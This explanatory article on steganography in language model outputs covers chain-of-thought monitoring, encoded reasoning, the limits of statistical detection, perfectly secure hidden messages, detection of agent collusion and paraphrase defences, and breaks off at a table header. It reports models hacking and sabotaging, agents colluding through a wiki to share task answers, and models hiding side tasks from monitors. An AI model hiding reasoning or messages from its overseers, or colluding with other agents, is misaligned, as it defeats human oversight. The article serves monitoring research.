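# Hidden information in language model outputs: decision-theoretic measures and the limits of monitoring

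## Hidden messages, monitors and the value of information

Steganography means hiding one message inside another so that an onlooker does not notice the hidden message or cannot read it. With ordinary encryption, an onlooker can see that a secret message exists but cannot read it. Aeneas the Tactician, an ancient Greek writer on warfare, described marking letters of a harmless text with secret ink. Steganography now matters for language models because people and software often check these models by reading the text they write. If a model could hide information in that text that only it or another model could recover, the check would miss it.

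### Two prisoners and a warden

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories introduced the subject's standard story in 1983. Two accomplices are held in cells far apart and want to plan an escape. They can exchange letters only through the warden's agents, and the warden lets a letter through only if he can read everything in it and it looks harmless. He allows letters because he hopes to trick one of the prisoners into accepting a forgery as genuine. The prisoners expect this, so they insist on authenticating each letter. The warden accepts this because authentication proves who wrote a letter without concealing what it says.

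Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* explains that the prisoners can trade some authentication for secrecy. Suppose each letter carries *r* bits of authentication, so that a forgery has about a 1 in 2^*r* chance of passing. The prisoners can use some of those bits for a hidden message and keep the rest for authentication, without losing any of the open message. With *r* = 10, a forgery passes about once in 1,024 tries. If the writer gives up 4 bits, each letter can carry one of 16 hidden messages, and a forgery passes about once in 64 tries. The warden may be unable to tell that the channel exists. Simmons showed that, under reasonable conditions, detecting it can be as hard as breaking the underlying cryptographic algorithm.

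The same roles apply to machines. The prisoner who writes the letter is the Sender, the accomplice who can decode it is the Receiver, and the hidden information is the payload. The warden is a monitor, meaning any person or system that inspects outputs for hidden or harmful content. A monitor that also sets up and scores a test for hidden information is an Auditor. The warden may alter letters as well as read them. In the Second World War, a US postal censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The reply, "is father dead or deceased?", suggested that the original wording carried a hidden message.

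Hidden information can travel by routes other than letters. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer could run an untrusted program on private data without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that a program could encode bits in the bill for its services, or vary its load on the machine so that another program could read the bits from the system's performance. A covert channel is any route that carries information the system's overseers did not intend it to carry or cannot read, though Lampson used the term only for routes not meant to carry information at all. Blocking every covert channel can take a lot of resources, and he suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might settle for limiting how much information the channels carry.

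### Reasoning traces

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train many current models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why a model's reasoning trace is worth monitoring. In the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, the computation for each token moves up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps therefore has to run through the written text, which serves as working memory. The model needs this trace on hard tasks but not on easier ones, though it may still write out its reasoning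 there because of a tendency left by training.

In practice, a good deal of information appears in reasoning traces. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their traces before misbehaving, which gave monitors a better chance of catching them than the actions alone. This happens partly because reinforcement learning typically rewards the final answer and doesn't directly supervise the trace, so the trace can contain material that would reduce the model's reward if it appeared in the answer.

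The architecture guarantees only that some of the reasoning on a hard task passes through the text, not that a human can understand that text or that it contains the incriminating part. The set of tasks that need a trace may also be shrinking. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, write that frontier models' growing ability to work without a trace already casts doubt on the future of this kind of monitoring. They add that Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, generally writes its reasoning out but can suppress information when instructed to.

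A model takes its own trace as input, so it can play both prisoners. Each step it writes shapes everything it writes afterwards, including the answer. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as "communicating with itself". The model is the Sender when it writes the trace and the Receiver when it uses it. The monitor, like the warden, reads the same text in between. The set-up is the same if a second model is the Receiver.

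### Missing reasons, strange language and codes

Researchers have documented several quite different problems with reasoning traces, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

An unfaithful trace omits the real reason for the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, count a trace as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision, even if it doesn't list every internal computation. They review an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the traces never mentioned the ordering. They also describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Analysis of its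 internals showed that it relied partly on something like a lookup table ("something near 36" plus "something near 60"), but when researchers asked how it had reached the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits.

This is much more common in some models than in others. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) inserted hints into 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). When a hint changed the answer, the model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates spanning 12.9 percentage points.

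An omission is a serious problem for a monitor, but it is not a hidden message. If the reason never appears in the text, no reader, including the model, can recover it from the text. The reasoning may have happened entirely in the model's internal computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls this "invisible reasoning" and distinguishes it from information hidden in the output.

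Some traces are odd or even unreadable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reproduce a sample that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found while testing OpenAI's GPT-5. It includes the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." They attribute such language to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which scores only the answer. Two models that are right equally often earn the same reward however strange their traces, so the reward does not push the wording back towards ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller measure the drift between human language and the model's output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They prove that this kind of training sets no upper limit on drift, while training on a fixed set of example texts does.

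The proof concerns what training permits, but how far models actually drift has to be measured. In 2025 they seemed not to have drifted very far, at least on benchmark problems. For *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade the traces of five reasoning models on hard questions that those models had answered correctly. Average legibility was between 97% and 100%, and no trace scored below the midpoint of the scale. But Sullivan and Koller found that reinforcement learning produced more drift than training on examples when the task was new to the model, and developers must train on such tasks to push capabilities further.

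An unreadable reasoning trace can still contain information. Emmons and colleagues grade a trace's legibility separately from its coverage, which is whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A trace in a language the user does not know can score 0 out of 4 for legibility and 4 out of 4 for coverage.

Encoded reasoning is a trace that helps the model that wrote it but whose useful content a monitor cannot read. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, define it by the model's dependence on conventions that go beyond normal meaning, such as a codebook. They propose three interventions to tell it apart from its neighbours, each of which measures how the probability of the model's original answer changes:

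- Remove the trace. If the probability barely moves, the model did not need the trace, and the reasoning in it may be a story told after the fact.
- Swap in an equally long trace from an unrelated problem. If the answer survives, the content of the original was doing no work, and the model was probably computing internally.
- Reword the trace while keeping its meaning. If the probability drops, the model was relying on something in the wording itself.

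Liu and colleagues tested these on models they had trained to show each fault. On a model with an unknown history, the rewording result is only a clue, because a paraphrase can lose honest content or leave a code intact.

Strange reasoning is hard to distinguish from encoded reasoning. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Jose in which removing the illegible parts of frontier models' traces considerably harmed performance. Those parts apparently helped the model but meant nothing to a human reader, so they were in effect encoded reasoning, even if nothing in training favoured secrecy. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy posted on the forum LessWrong, applies the term both to traces in a form the monitor cannot decode and to extra information inside text that seems legible. Only the latter matches the prisoners' situation, where the letter has to look innocent. Appearance is a poor guide to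 whether text contains a hidden message. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues point out that odd wording can be a harmless by-product of training, and that text with a hidden message can look entirely normal.

### What a signal is worth

Decision theory provides a way to measure how much a trace helps its reader. A decision-maker has to choose without knowing some fact. A utility function scores each choice by how well it turns out, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Expected utility is the average score, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The value of a signal, such as a trace, is the best expected utility with the signal minus the best without it.

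Suppose one of the prisoners has to say whether the east gate will be unguarded tonight, and the odds are even. With no further information, any answer is right half the time, so the best expected utility is 0.5. The prisoner then gets a signal that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the gate is guarded. The best policy is to follow the signal, which raises the expected utility to 0.8. The signal is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

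In symbols, let *Y* be the unknown fact, *X* what the decision-maker already has, *Z* the signal, *u* the utility function and *d* a rule that turns information into a decision. Then, with E standing for the expected value and each maximum running over the available rules *d*:

value of *Z* = max E[*u*(*Y*, *d*(*X*, *Z*))] − max E[*u*(*Y*, *d*(*X*))]

Because of the two maxima, a signal that is wrong 80% of the time is also worth 0.3 to someone who knows this, since doing the opposite is right 80% of the time. A signal that is right half the time is worth nothing. The value cannot be negative if the decision-maker is free to ignore the signal. However, a real model does not always make the best use of a signal, and estimates from experiments can be negative.

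The signal's value also depends on the decision. Suppose the gate is unguarded nine nights in ten. Answering "yes" every night already scores 0.9. When the signal is "no", the gate is still more likely to be open than not (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 against 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08), so the best answer remains "yes" and the signal adds nothing. Now suppose staying in the cell scores 0, walking through an unguarded gate scores 1, and walking into a guard scores −5. Without the signal, the best plan is to go every night, for an expected score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With it, the prisoner goes only when the signal is "yes", for an expected score of 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. The same signal is now worth 0.22, though an Auditor who scored only the yes-or-no answers would have valued it at zero.

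The value of information also depends on the reader, because different readers can carry out different rules *d*. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues give the example of a message in French, which contains information but has no value to readers who understand only English. Suppose the odds are even again, and a letter hides the 80% signal in remarks about the weather, using a code that the accomplice knows and the warden doesn't. The letter is worth 0.3 to the accomplice and nothing to the warden, even though the warden has read all of it.

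A warden who distrusts a letter can check whether it looks unusual compared with letters from innocent prisoners. Statistical tests can do this if he knows what innocent letters look like. He can also check whether the letter helps some readers more than others. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues propose measuring this difference with the steganographic gap, which compares the Receiver with a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. A letter in a good code can look ordinary and still help the Receiver more than the Sentinel, while a clumsy but honest letter can look unusual without giving the Receiver an advantage.

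## The prisoners' letters: comparing messages with innocent ones

A warden who has read thousands of innocent letters can compare each new one with them. The reference distribution *C*, also called the cover distribution, gives the probability of every possible innocent message, and *S* is the distribution of messages that carry a payload. In the classical account of steganography, the monitor has to decide whether a message came from *C* or *S*, and a hidden message is safe to the extent that *S* resembles *C*.

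### Two definitions of secrecy

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measured the resemblance with relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*C* ‖ *S*) = Σ *C*(*x*) ln[*C*(*x*) / *S*(*x*)]

The sum runs over all possible messages *x*. The result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) if the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A scheme is ε-secure if its divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

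Suppose half of all innocent letters mention the weather, and the prisoners' code raises that to 60% while changing nothing else. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02 nats.

Cachin's definition puts no limit on the warden's computing power. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, require only that no efficient test can tell the two kinds of message apart. They define this with a game in which the warden queries a machine that produces either letters with hidden messages or innocent letters of the same length, and he has to say which. He knows the prisoners' scheme, the history of their correspondence and the distribution of innocent letters, and he can choose the messages to be hidden. He lacks only the secret key. His advantage is the difference between the probability that he answers "hidden" when the machine is hiding messages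 and the probability that he answers "hidden" when it isn't. A scheme is secret if no warden with a given amount of time and a given number of queries can get an advantage above some small ε.

The two definitions can give opposite results. Suppose innocent messages are strings of 1,000 random bits, and the Sender's messages are strings that a good cipher generates from a 128-bit key. The Sender can then produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible strings. A warden with unlimited time could try every key and would almost never be wrong, but a warden with real computers could not tell the Sender's strings from random bits. Hopper and colleagues prove that this kind of secrecy is possible if and only if one-way functions exist and the Sender can draw samples of innocent messages. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography already assumes that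 they exist.

Hopper and colleagues' reference distribution covers the whole correspondence, because messages that look ordinary one at a time can look odd together. They give the example of data packets on a computer network, which carry consecutive sequence numbers. Any single odd number would look ordinary, but a Sender who used only odd numbers would soon make the warden suspicious.

### How often the best monitor is right

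Any rule for raising alarms picks out a set *A* of messages that trigger one. Let *S*(*A*) be the share of payload-carrying messages in that set, and *C*(*A*) the share of innocent ones. If half of all messages carry a payload, then:

accuracy = ½ *S*(*A*) + ½ [1 − *C*(*A*)] = ½ + ½ [*S*(*A*) − *C*(*A*)]

The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is the largest value of *S*(*A*) − *C*(*A*) over all sets *A*. The best possible monitor is therefore right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which ranges from 1/2, no better than a coin toss, when TV is 0 to 1 when TV is 1. The advantage in the game above is the same difference restricted to rules that a warden can run efficiently, so it can never exceed TV.

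In the weather example, the best rule is to suspect every letter that mentions the weather. This catches 60% of the coded letters and wrongly flags 50% of the innocent ones. TV is 0.1, and the warden is right 55% of the time.

For long texts TV is hard to calculate directly. Pinsker's inequality gives an upper limit from the divergence:

TV ≤ √(*D*/2)

A divergence of 0.02 nats means a TV of at most 0.1 and an accuracy of at most 55%, and the weather example almost exactly reaches both limits. Divergence adds up over independent messages, so 50 independent letters give 1 nat, which allows a TV of up to 0.71 and an accuracy of up to 85%. In the weather example, though, the warden's best strategy is to count the letters that mention the weather and suspect any prisoner with 28 or more out of 50, which is right about 76% of the time.

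The ceiling also applies to a monitor that has to keep its false alarms below a fixed rate. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) considers AI agents from different organisations that work on shared infrastructure. No organisation can look inside another's models, so a monitor can use only the agents' messages, tool calls and timing. Its detection rate can't exceed its false-alarm rate plus TV. With 1% false alarms and a divergence of 0.02 nats, its detection rate is at most 11%. Colluding agents need a divergence of no more than 0.005 nats per decision to keep every possible monitor's detection rate within five percentage points of its false-alarm rate.

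Monitors often see only part of the traffic. If messages are independent and the monitor sees a fraction ρ of them, Ghanem replaces *D* in the bound with ρ*D*. Seeing only a quarter of the messages therefore halves the limit on how far the monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate.

### When to raise the alarm

Assuming that hidden and innocent messages are equally likely simplifies the mathematics, but it is unrealistic for almost any monitor. Like the prisoner wondering about the east gate, the warden must decide under uncertainty, and the best decision depends on how common hidden messages are and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

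Let *p* be the share of messages that carry a payload. The ratio *S*(*x*)/*C*(*x*), called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the message *x* is if it carries a payload than if it is innocent. Multiplying the prior odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by this ratio gives the odds that the message carries a payload now that the warden has read it. Raising the alarm minimises the expected cost when:

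*S*(*x*)/*C*(*x*) > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Suppose one prisoner in 10,000 uses the weather code. If missing a plot and wrongly accusing someone are equally bad, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 9,999 before the warden should accuse a prisoner. Each letter that mentions the weather multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. After 50 letters that all mention the weather, the ratio is 1.2^50, or about 9,100, so the warden should still not accuse the prisoner. If missing a plot is 1,000 times worse, the threshold falls to about 10.

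The same arithmetic applies to reasoning traces. Suppose 1 trace in 10,000 hides something, and a test catches 90% of those traces while raising false alarms on 1% of the innocent ones. Among a million traces, 100 hide something, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent traces, so only 90 of its 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

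Catching 90% at a 1% false alarm rate, which is very good by the standards of the previous pages, requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.89, and hence a divergence of at least 1.58 nats. A Sender whose messages each add 0.02 nats of divergence would have to write at least 80 independent messages before any monitor could do this well.

A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In that case, running a second test with the same error rates on the flagged traces would leave 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. But if both tests react to strange wording, they will tend to flag the same innocent traces, and the second will add little.

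### Schemes that leave nothing to detect

If *S* and *C* are identical, every rule flags payload-carrying and innocent messages at the same rate. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does reading more messages if *S* and *C* match over the whole correspondence.

For a long time, perfect security looked like a special case of little practical use. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, noted that existing perfectly secure schemes had a vanishing rate, meaning that the hidden message became negligible relative to the surrounding text. They proved that much better rates were possible, but their basic set-up assumed that the parts of the surrounding text are independent and follow the same distribution. This assumption doesn't hold for ordinary language, where each word depends on the words before it.

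Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues removed that restriction in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2022), which presented the first algorithms guaranteed to be perfectly secure for any reference distribution, including the output of a language model. In tests with models that generate text, speech and images, the measured divergence was as small as the computer's numerical precision allowed, while three earlier methods produced divergences many orders of magnitude larger. The new approach also generally fitted more hidden information into the same amount of text than the less secure methods did. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that statistical detection may have "little value" within Cachin's model.

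The entropy of innocent messages, a measure of how much they vary, still limits how much a perfectly secure message can hide. If there is only one innocent way to answer a question, the answer can't hide anything. Below that limit, a Sender who knows *C* exactly can hide more information without making it easier to detect. This qualifies Ghanem's argument that hiding more information generally makes it easier to detect. The argument holds for a Sender with an imperfect idea of what innocent text looks like, which probably describes most Senders.

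The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The Sender and Receiver know the reference distribution exactly.
- They agreed on a secret key beforehand, over a secure channel.
- The monitor only reads the messages, and they arrive unaltered.

The wartime censor who changed "dead" to "deceased" would have violated the last of these. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also consider the first often unrealistic, because even good generative models only approximate complex distributions, and what counts as normal changes with time and context. In the 2002 version of their paper, Hopper and colleagues had a similar worry, that a person can't produce independent samples of what they might innocently have written, and that a real warden would take advantage of this.

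Unlike a human Sender, a language model generates text from explicit probabilities, which a program with access to them can read. If "innocent" means whatever this model would ordinarily write, the assumption that is hardest for a human Sender to meet becomes fairly easy to meet. However, the experiments used a separate program that queried the model and chose the text. They show that perfectly innocent-looking text can contain a hidden message, but they are not evidence that a model could run such a scheme unaided while writing out its reasoning.

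Evidence from outside the messages can also expose hidden communication. Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications*, an announcement of the result, warns that someone might find a steganography app on the user's phone.

### No certified sample of innocent reasoning

Even to detect an imperfect scheme, the monitor needs to know *C*. A prison has plenty of letters from people who aren't planning an escape, but Anwar and colleagues argue that nothing comparable exists for reasoning traces. Assembling a sample of innocent traces would require first establishing that none of them hides anything, which needs the detector that the sample was meant to provide.

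A monitor can use a large sample of the model's own traces as its innocent baseline, assuming that most are innocent, but any payloads in the sample make the measured distance too small. If a fraction *q* of the sample carries payloads, the distance between the sample and *S* is (1 − *q*) times the true TV. When half the sample carries payloads, a TV of 0.4 becomes 0.2. If the model encodes something in every trace, *q* is 1 and the measured distance is 0, because the monitor is comparing encoded traces with other encoded traces.

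Human reasoning or the traces of an older or simpler model could be used instead, which avoids this problem but creates another. Normal reasoning varies considerably between models and training procedures, as Anwar and colleagues point out, and reinforcement learning can move a model's language away from human usage even when the model is hiding nothing. If the substitute sample is at a TV of 0.2 from the model's true innocent traces, a test tuned to raise false alarms on 1% of the substitute could raise them on as many as 21% of the innocent traces, mostly because the model writes differently.

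This objection is weaker when a developer only wants to know whether a model's writing changed during training. Comparing earlier and later traces is a valid test for change, though it can't establish whether the change involves a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues still see a use for statistical methods that need little compute as a first screen before a more targeted assessment. In the example above, a screening test with 90% detection and 1% false alarms would cut a million traces to about 10,000 and raise the share that hide something from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. That could save a lot of work if the test had a sound reference distribution.

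### Looking for collusion in groups of agents

Experimenters can get around the missing sample by deciding in advance which agents are innocent. Several research groups have done this for collusion, where some agents secretly cooperate towards an outcome their operator hasn't approved. Collusion doesn't have to involve steganography, but it poses the same problem for a monitor, because every message may look fine on its own.

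*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose et al., 2026) introduces NARCBench, which compares colluding groups with honest ones. To remove verbal giveaways, Rose and colleagues wrote each scenario by hand so that no stock phrase would identify collusion, used the same agent names in the colluding and honest versions, and varied which option the colluders wanted. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, still distinguished the two kinds of group almost perfectly.

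Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that the comparison still contained a giveaway, because every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. They built a benchmark in which groups of three to eight agents discuss a case for four rounds and then vote, and they added agents that receive the instruction and refuse it. The published NARCBench probe had an AUROC of 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second published method, which flags agents whose internal state differs from normal, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers in their re-implementation.

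Timing also made detection look more useful than it was. A rule that checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option scores 0.990 after the vote, but it detects nothing before the vote, when an alarm could still change the outcome.

Monitors that only read the conversation did worse. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman gave a monitor every agent's public position in every round, and the best version they could build caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, even though they knew exactly which groups were innocent. This limit applies to monitoring positions, and subtler features of the wording might reveal more.

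Access to the models' internals helped. Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on agents who had all received the same prompt and chosen freely whether to collude, so the probe couldn't rely on differences in the instructions. It caught 45% of attempts to collude, with a 1% false-alarm rate. If 1 group in 100 were colluding, about 31% of such a monitor's alarms would be correct. A threshold that guaranteed the false-alarm rate for one set of prompts stopped doing so when the researchers reworded them, because the reference distribution had changed. The monitor then had to be recalibrated on new innocent examples.

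Outside the laboratory, researchers have no agents labeled as innocent, so they have to construct a comparison from the data. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, tried this on the public records of an incident from mid-2026. Thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models had used a small German wiki as a message board, mainly to pass each other answers to their tasks. Murtuza looked at pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours and counted how many came from two different agents. To estimate how many such pairs chance would produce, he shuffled the agents' names among the edits and counted again, repeating this 2,000 times.

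The first analysis wrongly found highly significant coordination, with a *p*-value of about 0.0005, the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can give. An earlier step had discarded every pair in which both edits came from the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs counted as coordination and no shuffle could exceed that. Murtuza noticed the error only because the two totals were identical.

The corrected analysis gave the opposite result. Of 27,162 pairs, 88.6% came from different agents, significantly fewer than expected by chance. Agents tended to edit the same page several times in a row. Murtuza cautions that the test has limited power to detect moderate coordination among 606 agents. When names are shuffled among so many agents, nearly every pair comes from two different agents, so coordination could raise the figure only slightly.

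But the agents were coordinating openly. A search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33 edits. After reading samples of the posts, Murtuza searched for the agents' own vocabulary, including "relay", "cohort" and "timer", and found 4,320 edits, almost a third of the total.

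## Loan summaries: paraphrasing compared with the gap

A monitor that can't tell whether a text hides something can still rewrite it. The wartime censor who changed "dead" to "deceased" did this to a telegram, and language models can now do it to almost any text. If the hidden information is in the choice of words or the layout, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning should destroy it. Researchers first studied paraphrasing as a defence against hidden messages, and later used it to test whether a model's reasoning trace contains a code.

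### Rewriting as a defence

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information survives a paraphrase. They first showed in a toy task that a code could help a model. They trained GPT-3.5 to hide an intermediate result in its choice of opening sentence. The model then matched the user's political views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered without intermediate steps. A control model that opened with a random sentence did no better than one that answered directly, so the benefit came from the code rather than the extra words. In two of the six training runs, however, the model failed to learn the code properly.

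Models in 2023 were so bad at hiding information in their answers that Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing against programs instead. Each program hid random bits in a language model's answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo then paraphrased each answer, and a decoder tried to recover the bits. In most cases, GPT-3.5-Turbo was weaker than the model that had written the answer. The programs could call language models freely and use a scheme fixed in advance, so the results probably overstate what a model could have hidden unaided. Roger and Greenblatt warn that this might not hold for future models, which could find schemes that no person has thought of.

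After paraphrasing, the programs could almost never get more than 2 bits through per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Roger and Greenblatt concluded that this would make encoded reasoning "mostly useless". But the figure is an average. They counted a message as received only if every bit arrived, and estimated a scheme's capacity as roughly the length of the message times the share of messages that arrived whole. A 30-bit message that gets through once in 15 answers counts as about 2 bits per answer. A limit this low would severely hamper a model that needed a long chain of hidden steps, each depending on the one before. It would matter much less to a model that only had to pass on one fact, such as an applicant's nationality, which takes a single bit if there are two possibilities.

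Paraphrasing barely lowered the quality of worked answers to maths problems, but it reduced the models' performance on open-ended instructions by 8%. Having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase GPT-4's output added about 50% to the waiting time and, at October 2023 prices, about 5% to the cost.

The paraphraser has to be too weak to decode a hidden message and copy it into the new version. But a weak model may recognise a suspicious choice without being able to make a different one. In Roger and Greenblatt's example, a large prime number in a piece of cryptographic code might carry a message, but the paraphraser can't replace it. A weak model may also fail to understand the text. If the order of two function calls could be a signal, the paraphraser has to determine whether swapping them would break the program. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising models for writing text that is hard to paraphrase.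 But if the best model that can't do steganography is far less capable than the models in everyday use, paraphrasing may reduce quality too much to be practical.

### From defence to test

Paraphrasing can also test for a code, as in Liu and colleagues' rewording check. The most direct method is to paraphrase each paragraph of the trace as the model writes it. Roger (2025) tried this in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, a study for Anthropic, and found that the interruption alone distracted the model. Asking the model to split its thoughts into marked blocks, without paraphrasing them, cut its accuracy on MATH, a set of maths problems, by 7%.

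Roger therefore moved the paraphrasing into training:

1. He took 10,000 traces with correct answers to maths problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them.
2. He trained one copy of the base model (the model as it was before it learned to reason through reinforcement learning) on the original traces, and another copy on the paraphrases.
3. He compared how well the two copies solved new problems.

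If the model had developed a code during reinforcement learning, the first copy could learn it from the original traces. The second copy would see only paraphrases without the code, so it should do worse.

The two copies scored almost the same on MATH. Smaller base models scored much lower, but paraphrasing made little difference to their scores either. When Roger had the traces paraphrased in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent, the results were slightly worse. This comparison was not quite fair, since he had removed paraphrases that differed greatly in length from the originals in the main experiment but not in this one.

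He also checked that the traces mattered. Copies he trained on empty traces, or on traces that only counted from 1 to 3,000, did poorly, so the benefit came from the reasoning and not just from more room to compute.

Roger roughly estimated how much encoded reasoning the test could have missed. Having read the paraphrases, he would be very surprised if they had broken less than a fifth of the link between wording and later reasoning. Encoded reasoning should then account for at most about five times the measured difference, or about 7 percentage points, while having a trace at all made a difference of more than 50 points. A measured difference of around 5 points in a future model would worry him a great deal, since encoded reasoning could then account for as much as 25 points. He acknowledged that the argument is weaker if a small amount of visible reasoning accounts for most of the 50 points,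 which it might.

Roger also cautions that a paraphraser might change the text in a way that preserves the code. One reader of the study pointed out that if every numbered list became a bulleted list, a new model could learn the same code in its new form. Roger shared this concern and had tried to prevent the problem by telling the paraphraser to standardise the text and by letting it choose its wording partly at random. The opposite error is also possible, because an unfamiliar style alone may make paraphrases harder for a base model to learn from.

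A code could also have helped the original model discover good ways of reasoning during reinforcement learning. The second copy might then learn these from the paraphrases without the code. Roger was more worried about codes in the meaning of the text, which paraphrasing would not remove. He guessed that the models of the time used these as little as they used codes in the wording.

### What system cards report

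Anthropic has since used the test on its strongest models. Anwar and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to have publicly reported evaluations meant to rule out encoded reasoning.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the same procedure with 11,000 maths transcripts and a newer paraphraser, which copied large chunks of the original less often. The two copies performed about equally well on AIME 2025, a maths competition. Anthropic concluded that most of the information the model uses in its traces on maths tasks is "likely human-understandable". Because of the cost, it tested a version from before the end of training. It argued that the final model would probably give a similar result, since encoded reasoning should emerge gradually and most of the reinforcement learning was already done.

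Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Mythos Preview, with 9,000 transcripts and an internal maths benchmark, and again found similar performance. It cautioned that a model that doesn't use a code may still leave out what a monitor needs to know. For example, in an evaluation that instructed models to carry out a secret side task, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 mentioned the task in its trace 26% of the time, down from 74% for Opus 4.5.

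By September 2026 Anthropic's published evidence had shifted towards what models can do on request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no section on encoded content, though Anthropic may still be running the test. The card does report that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its trace and at completing covert side tasks undetected, which the company took as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. This evidence doesn't replace the paraphrase test, because a model that can control its trace on request might not use a code in its ordinary work, and a code might emerge in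 training without anyone asking for one.

The two paraphrase tests also cover only maths. Anwar and colleagues point out that the method scores a trace by how much it helps with the task that produced it. If a trace contained a code that served some other purpose, even completely removing it by paraphrasing would not change the maths scores.

### Six ways to mark a summary

The test works only if the paraphraser removes the code. Anwar and colleagues checked whether it does by planting codes themselves, in a setting adapted from Farquhar and colleagues. A model summarises a loan application, then decides from the summary alone whether to accept it. The applicants are English or Welsh, and the data are biased so that the "correct" decision is always to accept the English and reject the Welsh. An applicant's finances alone predict this decision only about 70% of the time. If a model does much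 better, it must be getting information about nationality from the summary.

They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, both to write coded summaries and to make decisions from them. The training prompts didn't state the code, so the model had to learn it from examples. Two of the six codes were structural and changed only the layout. Two were syntactic and changed the words or grammar but not the meaning. In the two semantic codes, the content itself was the signal. Under the "sceptical memo" code, for instance, Welsh applicants' summaries included complaints about missing information on credit history and collateral, although the application form hadn't asked for any.

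Anwar and colleagues then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries per code in two ways. The mild paraphraser used Roger's prompt, which they had adapted for text other than maths. The aggressive one was instructed to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while preserving the content.

| Type | English / Welsh applicants | Decoding accuracy: original | After mild paraphrase | After aggressive paraphrase | Summaries damaged by aggressive paraphrase | Gap on originals (points) |
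|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
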